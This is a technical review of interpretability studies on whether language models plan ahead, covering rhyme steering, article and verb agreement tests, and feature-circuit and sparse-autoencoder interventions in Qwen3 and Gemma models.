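If steering at the end of the first line changes the model's predictions partway through the second, that is evidence that the model uses information from the steered position before it reaches the rhyme. A model that used this information only at the last word should show no earlier differences, apart from those that any disturbance would cause.

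But the line may change course for reasons unrelated to the new rhyme. In an example from Jacopin, Gemma 2 2B had to write the whole last line of a four-line verse whose natural rhyme was with "about". At the newline before it, Jacopin suppressed the features for that rhyme and injected a feature for "around". The line then began with "around" in 703 of 720 samples, compared with none without steering. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with "about".

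This change came about as early as the onset measures can register, but it did not prepare the line to end in "around" or a word that rhymes with it. The feature only made "around" more probable as the next token, and the model continued from there. Maar and colleagues used different vectors, which do redirect the rhyme, but those vectors could have a weaker version of the same effect, making some words more probable throughout the line without making the line any better suited to its ending.

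The regeneration test can distinguish these cases because it depends on which rhymes the changed words lead to. If steering changes the line arbitrarily, the regenerated words should belong to the target rhyme family no more often than before. A high steered rate means that the changed words favour the target family. The test does not show when the preparation began. For example, "Bathed in a golden" might lead to "light" solely because of "golden". A low rate also does not prove that the model had no plan, since it may have reached the intended rhyme through words that suit many endings.

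The steering position also affects how to interpret the regeneration rate. *Where's the Plan?* found that most models rely on the first rhyme word throughout the second line. In these models, the rate can show that a steered line prepares for the new rhyme, but not that a plan is stored anywhere other than at that word. In Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, steering at the newline gave values comparable to those from steering at the last word, so their preparation can change even when the first rhyme word and its vector stay the same.

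### Could ordinary word associations explain the result?

A line might lead to its rhyme only because both concern the same subject. A first line about a bird's wing suggests a second line about flight and birdsong, where "sing" fits. A model could stay on that subject without preparing for the rhyme and still write words from which "sing" is easy to regenerate. The chance baseline does not rule this out. It accounts for how common rhyming words are on average, but words from the other nine families may be less closely related to birds.

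Steering is a better control because the words of the first line stay the same. If the first line's subject alone determined the regenerated word, lines steered towards -ight would still lead to "sing" about as often as before, and rarely to "light". But the steered and unsteered rates match closely, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation, at least in models where both rates are well above chance.

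However, the steering vector may carry a theme as well as a sound, because many -ight words, such as "bright", "night" and "light", concern light and darkness. Steering might then make the model write about light, so that "golden" and "light" both appear because they suit the theme. Balancing the training lines prevents one word from dominating the vector, but cannot remove a theme that most of the words share. Families such as -ip and -it are more informative here because their words have less in common.

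It is debatable whether this would be an alternative to planning or a way of carrying it out. Under Hanna and Ameisen's definition, a representation of "light" that caused the model to write both "golden" and "light" could count as planning, whether the words were linked by sound, meaning or common usage. Word association is also how any context favours one ending over another. After "felt with all their", the word "might" is easy to predict because the phrase is common, and choosing that phrase is an effective way to prepare for an -ight rhyme. But if the vector contained only a general theme of light, the model would not have represented a target. Regeneration cannot distinguish these cases, since both could produce the same line.

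Copying within the line is a simpler source of error. If the model writes a rhyme word before the end of the line, that word remains in the text after the experimenter deletes the first line. The model may then repeat it or rhyme with it, even if the rest of the line doesn't prepare for the ending.

Jacopin had a similar problem when counting line endings in the "around" experiment. The number of lines ending in the injected word's rhyme family appeared to rise from 21 to 38 out of 720. But some of those lines already contained "around", and under the two strictest ways of excluding such lines, none of the steered lines counted as redirected. Jacopin had not planned this recount in advance and reports the results under six criteria. The equivalent check for regeneration would exclude every line that contains a word from the target family before its last word.

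## Choosing "a" or "an" before the noun

A program can easily check a word that must agree with a later one, such as "a" or "an", whereas preparation for a rhyme is hard to score. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "accountant", a model must first write "an". The noun begins at the next token, the shortest distance that Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning allows.

### Why "a" is a strong default

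*Automated Postediting of Documents* reports how often "a", "an" and "the" occur in 40 megabytes of Wall Street Journal text. "A" made up 28.2% of these articles, "an" 4.6% and "the" the rest. A model can therefore choose correctly between "a" and "an" about six times in seven by always writing "a".

Even a model that has a good idea of the noun may do best to write "a". Let $p(w)$ be the probability that the word after the article will be $w$, and let $V$ be the set of words that begin with a vowel sound. If the model's choice of article matches its expectations, the probability of "an" rather than "a" is

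$$P(\text{an})=\sum_{w\in V}p(w)$$

Suppose a model gives "accountant" a probability of 45% and divides the other 55% among "bookkeeper", "clerk" and "certified". "Accountant" is the most likely word, but "a" is the more likely article because the other three words all take "a". A model that always takes the most likely token will write "a" and perhaps continue with "bookkeeper", which is also a good answer.

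*We Found An Neuron in GPT-2* reports that it was hard to find any prompt that made this older model predict "an". The researchers gave up on the smallest version and moved to GPT-2 Large. It gave "an" a probability of 64% when the prompt described picking a pear from a pear tree and then began another sentence about an apple tree. In about 10 million tokens of ordinary text, "an" occurred 12,000 times but was the model's top prediction only 1,500 times. The researchers suggest that smaller models default to "a" because it is more common. But any model that is uncertain which word will follow the article will choose "an" too rarely, so a low count doesn't prove that the model has no information about that word.

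### The three datasets

Hanna and Ameisen built three sets of prompts, choosing tasks that the models had probably met in training:

| Task | Example prompt | Agreement word | Target | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a/an | Someone who handles financial records is | an | accountant | 458 (353 "a", 105 "an") |
| is/are | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is | 1 | 360 |
| el/la | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es | el | pulpo | 411 (223 "el", 188 "la") |

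The a/an set combines 108 professions with 350 concrete nouns. A Claude model wrote the descriptions, and the researchers removed or rewrote those that were too vague. They put one completed example before each a/an and el/la prompt, because without it the models wrote something other than an article.

A program generated the is/are set from the numbers 1 to 9 and a list of ten animals. There are 36 ways to subtract a smaller number from a larger one, which gives 360 prompts across the ten animals. Only eight of the 36 give a difference of 1, so about 80 prompts should call for "is".

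Hanna and Ameisen measured recall separately for "a" and "an". The recall for "an" is the share of prompts requiring "an" for which the model predicts "an" as its next token. Overall accuracy would hide failures on these prompts, because a model that always wrote "a" would score 77% on this dataset, with a recall of 1 for "a" and 0 for "an".

### Recall by model size

Every Qwen3 model, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, had recall above 0.8 for "a". The 0.6B and 1.7B models always chose "a", so their recall for "an" was zero. Recall for "an" rose steadily through the 4B and 8B models and first exceeded 0.8 at 14B.

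The models improved on is/are at a smaller size than on a/an. All the models did well on "are". On "is", the 0.6B and 1.7B models failed, the 4B model scored slightly below chance, and the models from 8B upwards were perfect.

One likely reason for the difference is that "is" depends only on the number 1, while "an" depends on identifying one noun among thousands. The a/an task also has more than one acceptable answer. An 8B model that writes "a" in preparation for "bookkeeper" is scored as wrong, although the article matches the planned noun. The 14B threshold therefore partly reflects the dataset and the scoring, and models may begin to plan at a smaller size. Hanna and Ameisen place the emergence of simple planning between 4 and 8 billion parameters.

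The Spanish results were weaker. Recall of "el" was high but not perfect, and recall of "la" improved with model size but never exceeded 0.6. The two articles are almost equally common in this dataset, so an imbalance in the prompts cannot explain the models' preference for "el". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that Qwen3 models are less capable in languages other than English and Chinese.

### Small models can find the answer

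A small model might fail the is/are task because it cannot subtract. To check this, Hanna and Ameisen supplied the verb themselves and let the model write the number. With the correct verb, every model gave the correct number. This is weak evidence that the models can subtract, since "is" almost determines the number, so they also supplied the wrong verb. The smaller models still gave the correct number nearly every time, producing phrases such as "there are 1 dog".

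The small models can therefore do the arithmetic, but they don't use the result to choose the verb. This may be because choosing the verb takes more steps at a single position. Before writing "is", a model must compute that one dog remains and then convert that number into a singular verb, whereas writing the number itself requires no conversion. A small model may compute the number in too late a layer to convert it. The control does not test this explanation, because it shows only that the number is available after the verb.

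The 14B and 32B models, by contrast, tended to write "1" after an incorrect "is", even though more than one animal remained. They seem more sensitive to agreement in both directions, using the number to choose the verb but also changing the number to fit a verb already in the text.

In the matching a/an test, every model wrote the expected noun more than 60% of the time when given the correct article, and the larger ones did so more than 80% of the time. Accuracy fell with the wrong article, but the best models still wrote the expected noun 30 to 40% of the time. A model that can write any word is unlikely to match the expected noun by chance, so these models are sometimes biased towards a particular noun strongly enough to write it after an article that doesn't fit. In the other cases, they may have switched to a noun that did fit.

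### Base models and Chinese measure words

Instruction tuning slightly lowered the recall of "an" in Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion parameters or more. It helped in the is/are task, where only the instruction-tuned models eventually reached a high recall of "is", although the base models could also give the correct number after the wrong verb. Hanna and Ameisen think this difference reflects the training data, because the a/an prompts resemble ordinary text while instruction tuning includes a lot of mathematics. Their results do not support a general claim that instruction tuning strengthens planning, as Maar and colleagues had suggested after their rhyme experiments.

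Hanna and Ameisen also looked for agreement in Chinese, where a measure word comes between a number and its noun, like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". Horses, cows and paintings take different measure words, so the model must choose the measure word before it writes the noun. The test used only ten sentences, such as one about four knights riding four horses. The researchers chose sentences for which the larger models already produced the expected word, so the test cannot measure how often a model chooses correctly.

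They used it for interventions instead. For each pair of sentences, they weakened the internal features for one planned noun and strengthened those for the other, then checked whether the measure word changed to match. The success rate generally rose with model size, from about 20% to 52.2%. This suggests that the models use information about the noun for more than English grammar, but ten sentences are too few for a reliable rate.

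### Steering the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues tested article choice by steering models towards a different answer. They used 20 nouns in ten pairs, each with one noun that takes "an" and one that takes "a", such as eye and heart, elephant and whale, and airport and hospital. Each noun had 18 questions that strongly suggested it, 13 for estimating the steering vector and five for testing it. Each pair also had seven neutral questions that either noun could answer, such as "What large mammal is endangered?"

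A Claude model wrote 30 questions for each of 100 nouns. To keep the questions easy, the researchers used only those that at least two of three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters answered correctly. They then kept the nouns with at least 18 remaining questions. Two solved examples came before every question, one with the answer "a bicycle" and the other with "an airplane", so the models had seen both articles.

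The steering vector was again an average difference, this time between questions for one noun and questions for the other. Maar and colleagues tried adding it at the question's last word, the question mark or the following newline, in the middle 80% of each model's layers, and kept the best combination. The last word usually worked best. The prompt continued with "Answer:" after the newline, so the intervention came several tokens before the article.

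Steering made the target noun more frequent in the answers and shifted the articles in the predicted direction in all 23 models. When Maar and colleagues steered a model from "eye" towards "heart", for example, it wrote "an" less often and "a" more often. But steered models still used the target noun less often than they did when answering questions meant to elicit it. Steering fell far short when the question strongly suggested the original noun and worked better on neutral questions. Maar and colleagues suggest that information about the answer is spread over several positions and layers, so a change at one of them cannot fully replace it.

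The instruction-tuned models responded more strongly than the base models to neutral questions, but suggestive questions showed no clear pattern. The mechanism seems to differ from the one for rhyme. The two attention heads that carry rhyme information in Gemma2 9B contribute little to question answering. A head in a much later layer appears to matter more.

The shift in articles is weaker evidence of backward planning than its consistency suggests. Every pair contrasts a noun that takes "an" with one that takes "a", so the steering vector may contain information about the article as well as the noun. Steering might then change the article directly, without the model using the noun to choose it. Steering between two nouns that take the same article would be a useful control, since it should change the noun but not the article.

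### Steering the number in Gemma3 27B

Maar and colleagues addressed this problem in a smaller experiment on verbs. They gave Gemma3 27B questions such as "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" and started its answer with "Now there". Half of the 80 questions had the answer 1 and half had the answer 3. For each answer, they used 30 questions to estimate the steering vector and 10 to test it. Without steering, the model chose the correct verb and number at least 97% of the time.

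They then steered at the question mark towards the other answer:

| Change attempted | New verb produced | New number produced |
|---|---|---|
| From "is 1" to "are 3" | 52.8% | 0.0% |
| From "are 3" to "is 1" | 9.4% | 9.0% |

Maar and colleagues label these results only by answer, apparently meaning the answer before steering. This fits their statement that steering sometimes changed the answer from 3 to 1. If they meant the answer after steering, the rate of this change would be zero.

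When the original answer was 1, steering often changed the verb but never produced the number 3, as one would expect if the vector altered information about the verb but not the planned number. This is evidence against the idea that one representation of the answer controls both words, at least for that direction of steering.

The opposite change is more promising. In the question about keys, steering produced "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. To test whether the verb alone had changed the number, the researchers wrote "is" into the prompt without steering, and the model never answered "1". The vector must therefore have affected the number other than through the verb. Maar and colleagues conclude that it captured a representation of the planned answer in at least some cases.

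If the question about keys was among the ten test questions, it would account for 9.3 percentage points of the 9.4-point effect for "is". The control also depends on the model. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B did tend to write "1" after an incorrect "is", so changing the verb in those models could change the number even if steering had affected nothing else.

### A shift under steering and a correct choice

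A single model could produce the article results of both studies, although they can look contradictory. Maar and colleagues found an effect in every model, including the smallest, with 1 billion parameters, while Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters never chose "an". If a model normally gives "an" a probability of 5%, and steering towards "eye" raises this to 20%, a large sample of answers will show a clear shift towards "an". But the most likely token will still be "a" every time, so a test that looks only at that token will find that the model's recall of "an" is zero.

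A shift shows that information added at an earlier position can influence the article, but not that the model's own information is strong enough to overcome the preference for "a". Recall measures whether the model chooses correctly by itself, but it can't show how. A model might have learned that "an" often follows descriptions of financial work without representing "accountant" at all, which is why Hanna and Ameisen also intervened on the features for planned words.

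Kim and Lee (2026) used a different form of steering in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* and found large effects in small models. An allomorph is one of the forms a word or word part can take, such as "a" or "an". Kim and Lee studied instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (3 billion) and Gemma 3 (1 billion).

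They first trained a classifier on the models' token embeddings to separate words that follow "a" from words that follow "an". The training words all had spellings that match their sound, such as "banana" and "apple". When tested on 41 to 50 tokens that are exceptions, such as "hour" and "university", the classifier made at most two errors per model. The direction $d$ it learned in the embeddings therefore reflects the opening sound and not only the first letter.

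Next, they trained a linear map $W_\ell$ that takes the hidden state just before the article and predicts the final hidden state one position later, from which the model predicts the following word. In the late layers, the correct word was among the top five predictions about 90% of the time. The map also let them carry the sound direction back to the position before the article:

$$s_\ell=\frac{W_\ell^{\top}d}{\lVert W_\ell^{\top}d\rVert}$$

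Finally, they replaced the part of the hidden state that lies along $s_\ell$ with its average value for the other article. If $\mu$ is that average, the new state is

$$h'_\ell=h_\ell-(h_\ell^{\top}s_\ell)\,s_\ell+\mu\,s_\ell$$

At the best layers, this reversed 84 to 90% of the models' article choices. In Llama-3.3-70B, the same procedure reversed 86%.

These rates don't measure how often the models choose correctly on their own. Kim and Lee kept only passages in which the model's first choices were the correct article and the correct next word, and balanced the sample between "a" and "an". A model that rarely chose "an" could still do well on the remaining passages.

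Part of the steering effect also has a simpler possible explanation. In the last layers, the hidden state already contains the model's decision about the article. A map trained to predict the next word can use that decision as a clue, because "an" is nearly always followed by a word that starts with a vowel sound. The direction $s_\ell$ may therefore partly represent the article itself. This would fit the result in the 70B model, where steering worked only in the final layers, later than the prediction of the next word. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their method does not identify the exact computation.

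### Is "an accountant" one stored phrase?

A model might have learned "an accountant" as a single unit that spans several tokens. It would then select the whole phrase at once, without using the noun to choose the article.

Hanna and Ameisen raise this objection and reply that the models show the same behaviour in "there is 1 dog left", where a stored phrase is much less plausible because the model has to calculate the number from the prompt. This reply is reasonable but not conclusive, since "is 1" could itself be a common phrase that the model selects after doing the subtraction. Even then, the model would have found the number before writing the verb. The objection therefore casts more doubt on whether the model reasons backwards from its target than on whether it looks ahead.

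A link learned from common usage, like the one between "golden" and "light" in a couplet, could still count as planning under their definition. But a stored phrase would not generalise to words the model had never seen, and an experiment can test this.

Kim and Lee did so with made-up tokens. For each model, they generated 500 artificial embeddings that resembled those of real words, removed the component along the sound direction $d$, and added back a chosen amount:

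$$z(\alpha)=\tilde z+\alpha d$$

Here $\tilde z$ is the embedding without its sound component, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the token resembles a word that begins with a vowel sound. They placed the token in a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ...", asked for an English translation, and supplied its opening, "I saw". Chinese has no equivalent of the choice between "a" and "an", so the Chinese sentence did not indicate which article to use.

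When $\alpha$ had a value typical of words with a consonant sound, the models almost always chose "a". At a value typical of words with a vowel sound, they mostly chose "an", though by a smaller margin. This is better evidence against the stored-phrase explanation than the is/are task provides, because the models could not have stored a phrase containing a token that did not exist during training, and only the token's sound component changed. The same change had little consistent effect when Kim and Lee asked the models directly whether the word began with a vowel sound, so asking a model this question would be a poor substitute for observing which article it writes.

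The made-up token was already in the prompt, however, so the models only had to anticipate copying it. Before writing the article in the accountant task, a model must identify the noun from a description and use its sound to choose between "a" and "an". Small models may be able to choose the right article for a given word and still fail this task because they don't identify the noun early enough.

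## Tracing planned words through internal features

To test whether a model writes "an" because it has already identified the next noun as "accountant", researchers look for an internal representation of that word, change it, and see whether the article changes too. Hanna and Ameisen ran this kind of test with features, as did Nainani and colleagues. A good feature lets the experimenter change one concept and leave the rest alone, whereas a steering vector changes everything that tends to differ between two sets of prompts.

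### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Nainani and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, and Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders. Both tools read a vector $h$ from the model and re-express it with a much larger set of features, nearly all of them inactive on any given text:

$$z=f(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat y=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first equation computes the encoding $z$, in which each entry is the activation of one feature. The function $f$ sets most entries to zero, for example by replacing all negative values with zero. The second equation decodes $z$ by adding up the active features' columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, each multiplied by its feature's activation.

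A sparse autoencoder reads a vector and is trained to make $\hat y$ match that same vector. A transcoder reads an MLP's input and is trained to make $\hat y$ match the MLP's output, so it can stand in for the MLP's computation. In both cases, training reduces the tool's error and keeps $z$ sparse while leaving the language model unchanged. The transcoders for Qwen3 have 163,840 features per layer at every model size.

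To find out what a feature represents, researchers look at the texts that activate it most strongly. They also multiply its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ by the vectors for the output tokens to see which tokens the feature directly promotes or suppresses.

An experimenter intervenes by replacing $z$ with an edited version $z'$ and adding the difference to the real MLP output:

$$\Delta=W_{\text{dec}}(z'-z)$$

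If a feature has activation 4 and decoder column $v$, setting the activation to zero adds $-4v$, and multiplying it by five adds $16v$. Only this difference enters the model, so whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct stays in place.

### How to compute a feature circuit

A feature circuit is the same kind of map as the attribution graph in the Haiku study, and Hanna and Ameisen computed theirs with the same method. They replaced each MLP with its transcoder and added an error term equal to the difference between the two outputs on the prompt being studied. The replacement model therefore gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but not on others, where the errors would be different.

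They next hold two things fixed at the values they had on that prompt: the attention weights, and the denominators in layer normalisation, which rescale the vectors. With these fixed, the path from one feature to another involves only multiplication by constants and addition. If feature $s$ has activation $z_s$ and output column $v_s$, and feature $t$ reads the vector along direction $w_t$, the direct effect of $s$ on $t$ is

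$$A_{s\to t}=z_s\,w_t^{\top}Jv_s$$

where the matrix $J$ collects the fixed steps in between. For an output token, $w_t$ is that token's output vector minus the average over the vocabulary.

These values are exact under the stated assumptions, but they leave out any effect a feature has on where the model attends. This omission matters for rhyme, which depends heavily on attention back to the first line. Hanna and Ameisen traced connections for at most 7,500 features per prompt, which took seconds in the smallest model and a minute or two in the 14B model. They then removed the less influential features and grouped and labelled the rest by hand.

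### The accountant circuit

Given the example prompt "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist. Someone who handles financial records is", Qwen3-14B continues with "an". At the final "is", the circuit contains features for accounting and accountants. These features activate others that promote the word "accountant" or its opening "acc", which in turn activate features that promote "an".

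The accounting features are active in all kinds of text about accounting, including text that requires no planning, so they are expected in a prompt about financial records. The evidence for planning is the path from these features to "an", because the article is related to accounting only through the noun that follows it.

To test many prompts without labelling each circuit, Hanna and Ameisen wrote a rule for finding planning features. A feature qualifies if it is active at the last token of the prompt and either promotes the expected noun (or its first letters) or has that noun in five of the ten texts that activate it most. They then measured what share of the prompt's total influence on the output passed through these features. On prompts requiring "an", this share was larger when the model chose correctly, but it was never large, perhaps because much of the circuit only determines that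 some article should come next.

### Setting features to zero or multiplying them by five

An influence score describes the replacement model, so Hanna and Ameisen also intervened in the real model. They set the planning features to zero on prompts where a model had chosen the right article, and multiplied them by five on prompts where it had chosen the wrong one.

Zeroing the features lowered the probability of the correct article on "an" prompts, and multiplying them raised it greatly, slightly more so in the larger models. Neither change had much effect on "a" prompts. As a control, the researchers randomly picked the same number of features from those active at the last token. Zeroing these occasionally did some harm, but multiplying them did not help. The control matches the number of features but not their strength, so it is better at ruling out general disruption as an explanation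 than at ruling out an unusually influential set of features.

Hanna and Ameisen attribute the difference between "a" and "an" to the model's strong default to "a". The model needs the planned noun to override that default and write "an", but it writes "a" before "bookkeeper" whether or not it has planned the word.

The way they measured the effect probably exaggerates the contrast. Suppose a model considers only the two articles, and the raw score of "a" starts 4 points above that of "an". The planned noun adds 5 points to whichever article suits it:

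| Expected noun | Correct article's lead | Probability | Lead with the feature at zero | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accountant | 1 | 73% | −4 | 2% |
| bookkeeper | 9 | 99.99% | 4 | 98% |

In this invented case, the feature contributes equally to "a" and "an", but removing it causes a drop of 71 percentage points in the "an" row and only 2 in the "a" row. A model could therefore be planning on "a" prompts even if the measured effect there is near zero. Multiplication also couldn't improve results much on those prompts, because the models already chose "a" reliably.

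The results on verbs were similar. Features for the number 1 promoted "is", and changing them affected only the prompts that required "is". Features for larger numbers were rarer, especially above 3. The interventions had almost no effect on the Spanish articles, mainly because few planning features were active. The active ones responded to the English word, even though English nouns have no grammatical gender.

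### Does the noun promote the article directly?

The accountant feature might promote "an" directly. If its output column happened to resemble the vector for "an", amplifying the feature would raise the article's score without the model working back from noun to article.

To test whether the planning features act through later features, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features while holding all others at their original values. Zeroing the planning features then did less harm, and multiplying them by five lowered the probability of the correct article as often as it raised it. Most of the effect must therefore pass through other features, such as those that promote "an".

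The researchers found further support when they amplified the same planning features in the middle of unrelated children's stories. The models often wrote the planned noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. This counts against a built-in link between noun and article, and shows that the features' effect on the article depends on context.

For Chinese measure words, the direct effect was about half the size of the full effect. Some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns, which may explain this. The transcoders often had no feature for the specific measure word, but the difference between the two effects suggests that something in the later MLPs served that function. Comparing the full and blocked interventions can therefore reveal a step that is missing from the circuit.

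### What 4B and 8B models lack when they fail

Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters choose "an" correctly on some prompts and not on others. They might fail because the planning features are inactive, or because those features are not properly connected to the ones that promote articles. Hanna and Ameisen examined the first possibility by counting active planning features on the "an" prompts:

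| Qwen3 model | When the model chooses "an" | When it chooses wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | No correct cases | Very few |
| 4B and 8B | Many | Notably fewer |
| 14B | Many | Many, though slightly fewer |

At 4B and 8B, the failures therefore coincide with missing planning features. The connection from planning features to the choice of article seems to be present, because multiplying whatever features were active by five improved that choice in these models too. This is why Hanna and Ameisen describe these models' circuits as "nascent" rather than absent.

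However, the rule counts only features for the noun in the dataset, so a model that prepares for "bookkeeper" and writes "a" will appear to lack planning features. Such cases could explain some of the gap at 4B and 8B. The 14B model's errors need another explanation, because its features for the expected noun were usually active when it chose the wrong article.

### A circuit that fetches the rhyme late

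Hanna and Ameisen used couplets to study longer-range planning. Qwen3-32B wrote first lines on 43 topics, from coming of age to weather and climate, and 985 lines remained after filtering. Each model then wrote a second line, choosing the most likely token at each step.

After "Two hearts entwined where vows take root", the 0.6B model wrote "And where the stars are born, they sing", while the 14B model wrote "A love that grows in tender fruit". The larger models rhymed more than half the time, with the 14B model reaching about 60%, and the smaller ones failed more often. If a matching vowel counts as a rhyme, as in "craze" and "page", the 8B model succeeded in over 70% of couplets and the 14B model in about 80%.

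The researchers kept the couplets that rhymed, up to 100 per model, and traced each rhyme word back through the circuit. In one couplet, Qwen3-14B follows the line "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The model writes the first half of its line with little sign of planning, then retrieves the rhyme from the first line once features for the approaching end of the line become active. Features for the sound "-ayed" then appear in the second line and stay active until the model writes "laid".

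Hanna and Ameisen used interventions to establish that the line-ending features cause the model to look back, since a circuit with fixed attention weights cannot show this. Besides the tests already described, they suppressed the features that mark the approaching end of the second line, which largely prevented rhyming in all but the smallest model.

The researchers also identified the five attention heads whose attention to the first line fell most when the features were suppressed. Redirecting only these heads to the start of the text lowered the rhyme rate well below the 100% the models had achieved on the selected couplets, but the rate was still 20 to 30 percentage points higher than when the researchers suppressed the features directly. These heads account for a substantial part of the models' rhyming, though evidently not all of it.

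### Replacing the rhyme

The sound features at the end of the first line are the best candidates for a plan, but they are hard to collect. Qwen3 represents "-ayed" with one set of features for the vowel and another for the final "d", and most of their top-activating tokens are word fragments. Hanna and Ameisen looked for features whose ten top-activating tokens were all under five characters and did not mostly repeat one word. At least seven of the ten also had to start with the same vowel or end with the same consonant. This rule lets in few irrelevant features but excludes many relevant ones.

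The researchers steered these features with multipliers of −3 and 7, taking the new features from a random couplet with a different rhyme. The 8B and 14B models produced an exact rhyme with the new sound about 40% of the time and a matching vowel up to 60% of the time.

Hanna and Ameisen compare the 40% with the 60% of couplets that the 14B model rhymes normally. This comparison makes the 40% look better than it should, because they steered only couplets the model had already rhymed. However, the features their rule missed were still promoting the old rhyme. The 40% is good evidence of forward planning in the larger models, but a poor measure of how much of the rhyme these features control.

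The words before the rhyme also changed. In the 8B and 14B models, the steered line diverged from the original sooner than a line sampled at random did. In the 0.6B and 1.7B models, steering changed the line no more than random sampling did.

### Four comparisons of original and steered lines

To find out whether the changed words suited the new rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from each original line and each steered line. This gave them two unfinished lines for the same couplet, and they had the model finish both under two conditions:

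- With steering towards the new rhyme, the model supplied that rhyme about equally often after the original line and after the steered one.
- Without steering, it supplied the original rhyme nearly 100% of the time after the original line and about 60% of the time after the steered one.

If the steered line had prepared for the new rhyme, it should have helped the model reach it. On the whole it did not, which is the main reason to conclude that Qwen3 plans forward but not backward in couplets. The original line suits the original rhyme better in the results without steering, but this is only weak evidence of preparation because selecting successful couplets guarantees that figure of nearly 100%.

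The first line remained in context throughout, and the sound features could still supply a rhyme whatever words came before it. This test would barely have detected a line that made the new rhyme only slightly easier. In the 8B and 14B models, both comparisons leaned in the direction backward planning predicts, so their results are better described as weak evidence of preparation than as evidence that there was none.

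### Amplifying a word in a children's story

The 14B model used a different circuit for some couplets. A feature for the word "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night", and might have prompted the whole phrase. Hanna and Ameisen collected such features, which promote a rhyme word before the model reaches it. They then tested them outside poetry on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories in which a model has little reason to be planning for "night" already.

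For each model, the researchers chose the ten words with the most features of this kind. They amplified each word's features by a factor of three, five or seven and had the model continue 100 fragments of 5 to 15 tokens. Without intervention, one story continued "She saw a cat and started to follow it". When they amplified the features for "night", the girl "saw a cat in the night". Amplifying those for "dream" led to phrases such as "recurring dream" and "American dream".

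An output counted as a success if it contained the word, was coherent up to that point, and had adapted the preceding words to fit. A program checked for the word, and a Claude model judged coherence, agreeing with human judgement on 80% of a sample. Claude's judgements of adaptation were unreliable, so the researchers assessed 100 examples per model by hand.

Larger models wrote the word more often and adapted the context more often, but their outputs were no more coherent. Even at 14B, only 10% of outputs met all three conditions. Stronger amplification could also make the model write the word where it did not fit, or repeat it endlessly.

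"Recurring" is a convincing adaptation because few words other than "dream" commonly follow it, while "in the" is much less convincing because almost any noun could follow it. The experiment shows that a feature for a word can sometimes lead the model to write a phrase that suits that word. It doesn't show how often a model does this unprompted, and the features appeared in only a small minority of couplets.

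### Two criteria for planning in code

Nainani and colleagues wanted a test that did not assume where the target would be. They defined planning by two criteria:

- future-token encoding, which requires a feature that promotes a token before that token's turn comes;
- precursor influence, which requires that suppressing this feature change the tokens leading up to the target.

These resemble forward and backward planning, but precursor influence is a weaker criterion than Hanna and Ameisen's second condition. It requires showing that the earlier tokens change when the feature is suppressed, but not that the original tokens made the target more fitting.

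The search starts from a finished output of Gemma-2-2B. At each token, the researchers look for the sparse autoencoder features that raised the probability $m$ of the token the model wrote next. Removing every feature in turn would take too long, so they estimate the effect of reducing a feature's activation from $a$ to zero by averaging the gradient at ten points along the way:

$$\widehat{\Delta m}=-a\cdot\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{(1-k/10)a}$$

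The researchers keep enough features to hold the correct token's probability above 60% and check which tokens each feature promotes. Any of these tokens that appears later in the output is a possible target. For each target, the researchers group the features that promote it, suppress the group, and have the model generate the rest of the text again. This last step took about 240 of the project's 250 hours of graphics-processor time.

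The autoencoders came from Gemma Scope, a public set for Gemma models, and had 16,384 features for each of the 26 layers. Google trained them on the base model, but Nainani and colleagues also applied them to the instruction-tuned version, which may have introduced some mismatch.

### Sorting by the second element

In one task, the instruction-tuned model has to write a Python function that sorts a list of pairs, such as school subjects and marks, by the second value in each pair. After `return sorted(marks`, it writes `, key=lambda x: x[1])`. Python counts from zero, so `x[1]` is the second value.

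When the model was about to write the comma after `marks`, features promoting "1" were already active, although the digit was several tokens away. This meets the first criterion. When the researchers suppressed these features with a strength of −80, the model left out the comma, `key` and `lambda` and wrote only a closing bracket, giving `return sorted(marks)`. This meets the second criterion.

The altered function runs, but it sorts by the first value. Given English 88, Science 90, Maths 97 and Social sciences 82, it would return the subjects in alphabetical order instead of putting Social sciences first. The model needs the comma only if it will specify a sorting key, so this is a persuasive example of information about a later token affecting an earlier one.

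The digit 1 appears nowhere in the prompt, so the model was not copying it. The features might still represent "second", which the instruction does mention, rather than the digit the model will write. This would be planning for a concept instead of a token, which Hanna and Ameisen's definition allows.

A similar change occurred in a task that asks for the largest number one can form from a list of digits. The model normally begins with `digits.sort()`, and features for "sort" are active before it writes `digits`. When those features were suppressed, the model began with `max_num = 0` and wrote code to find the largest single digit. For the list 1, 2, 3, that code returns 3, but the correct answer is 321.

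### A mixture of planning and improvisation

On the carrot couplet, the same procedure found only improvisation in Gemma-2-2B. Results were mixed on programming tasks from MBPP, a collection of 974 basic Python problems. The model solved 120 of them when it always chose the most likely token. Of the 60 tasks for which Nainani and colleagues report classifications, 13 showed planning, 11 showed improvisation, and 36 were too ambiguous to label. The model's strategy could change between similar tasks, and even from one token to the next within a task.

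Some cases were ambiguous because the supposed target was already in the prompt, so a feature for it might have represented that earlier appearance rather than a planned word. In others, suppression broke the output. In the largest-number task, suppressing features for a minus sign at a later token made the model write lines of quotation marks. The strength was −80, the same as in the sorting example, so some of these interventions are close to the strength at which the model's output breaks down.

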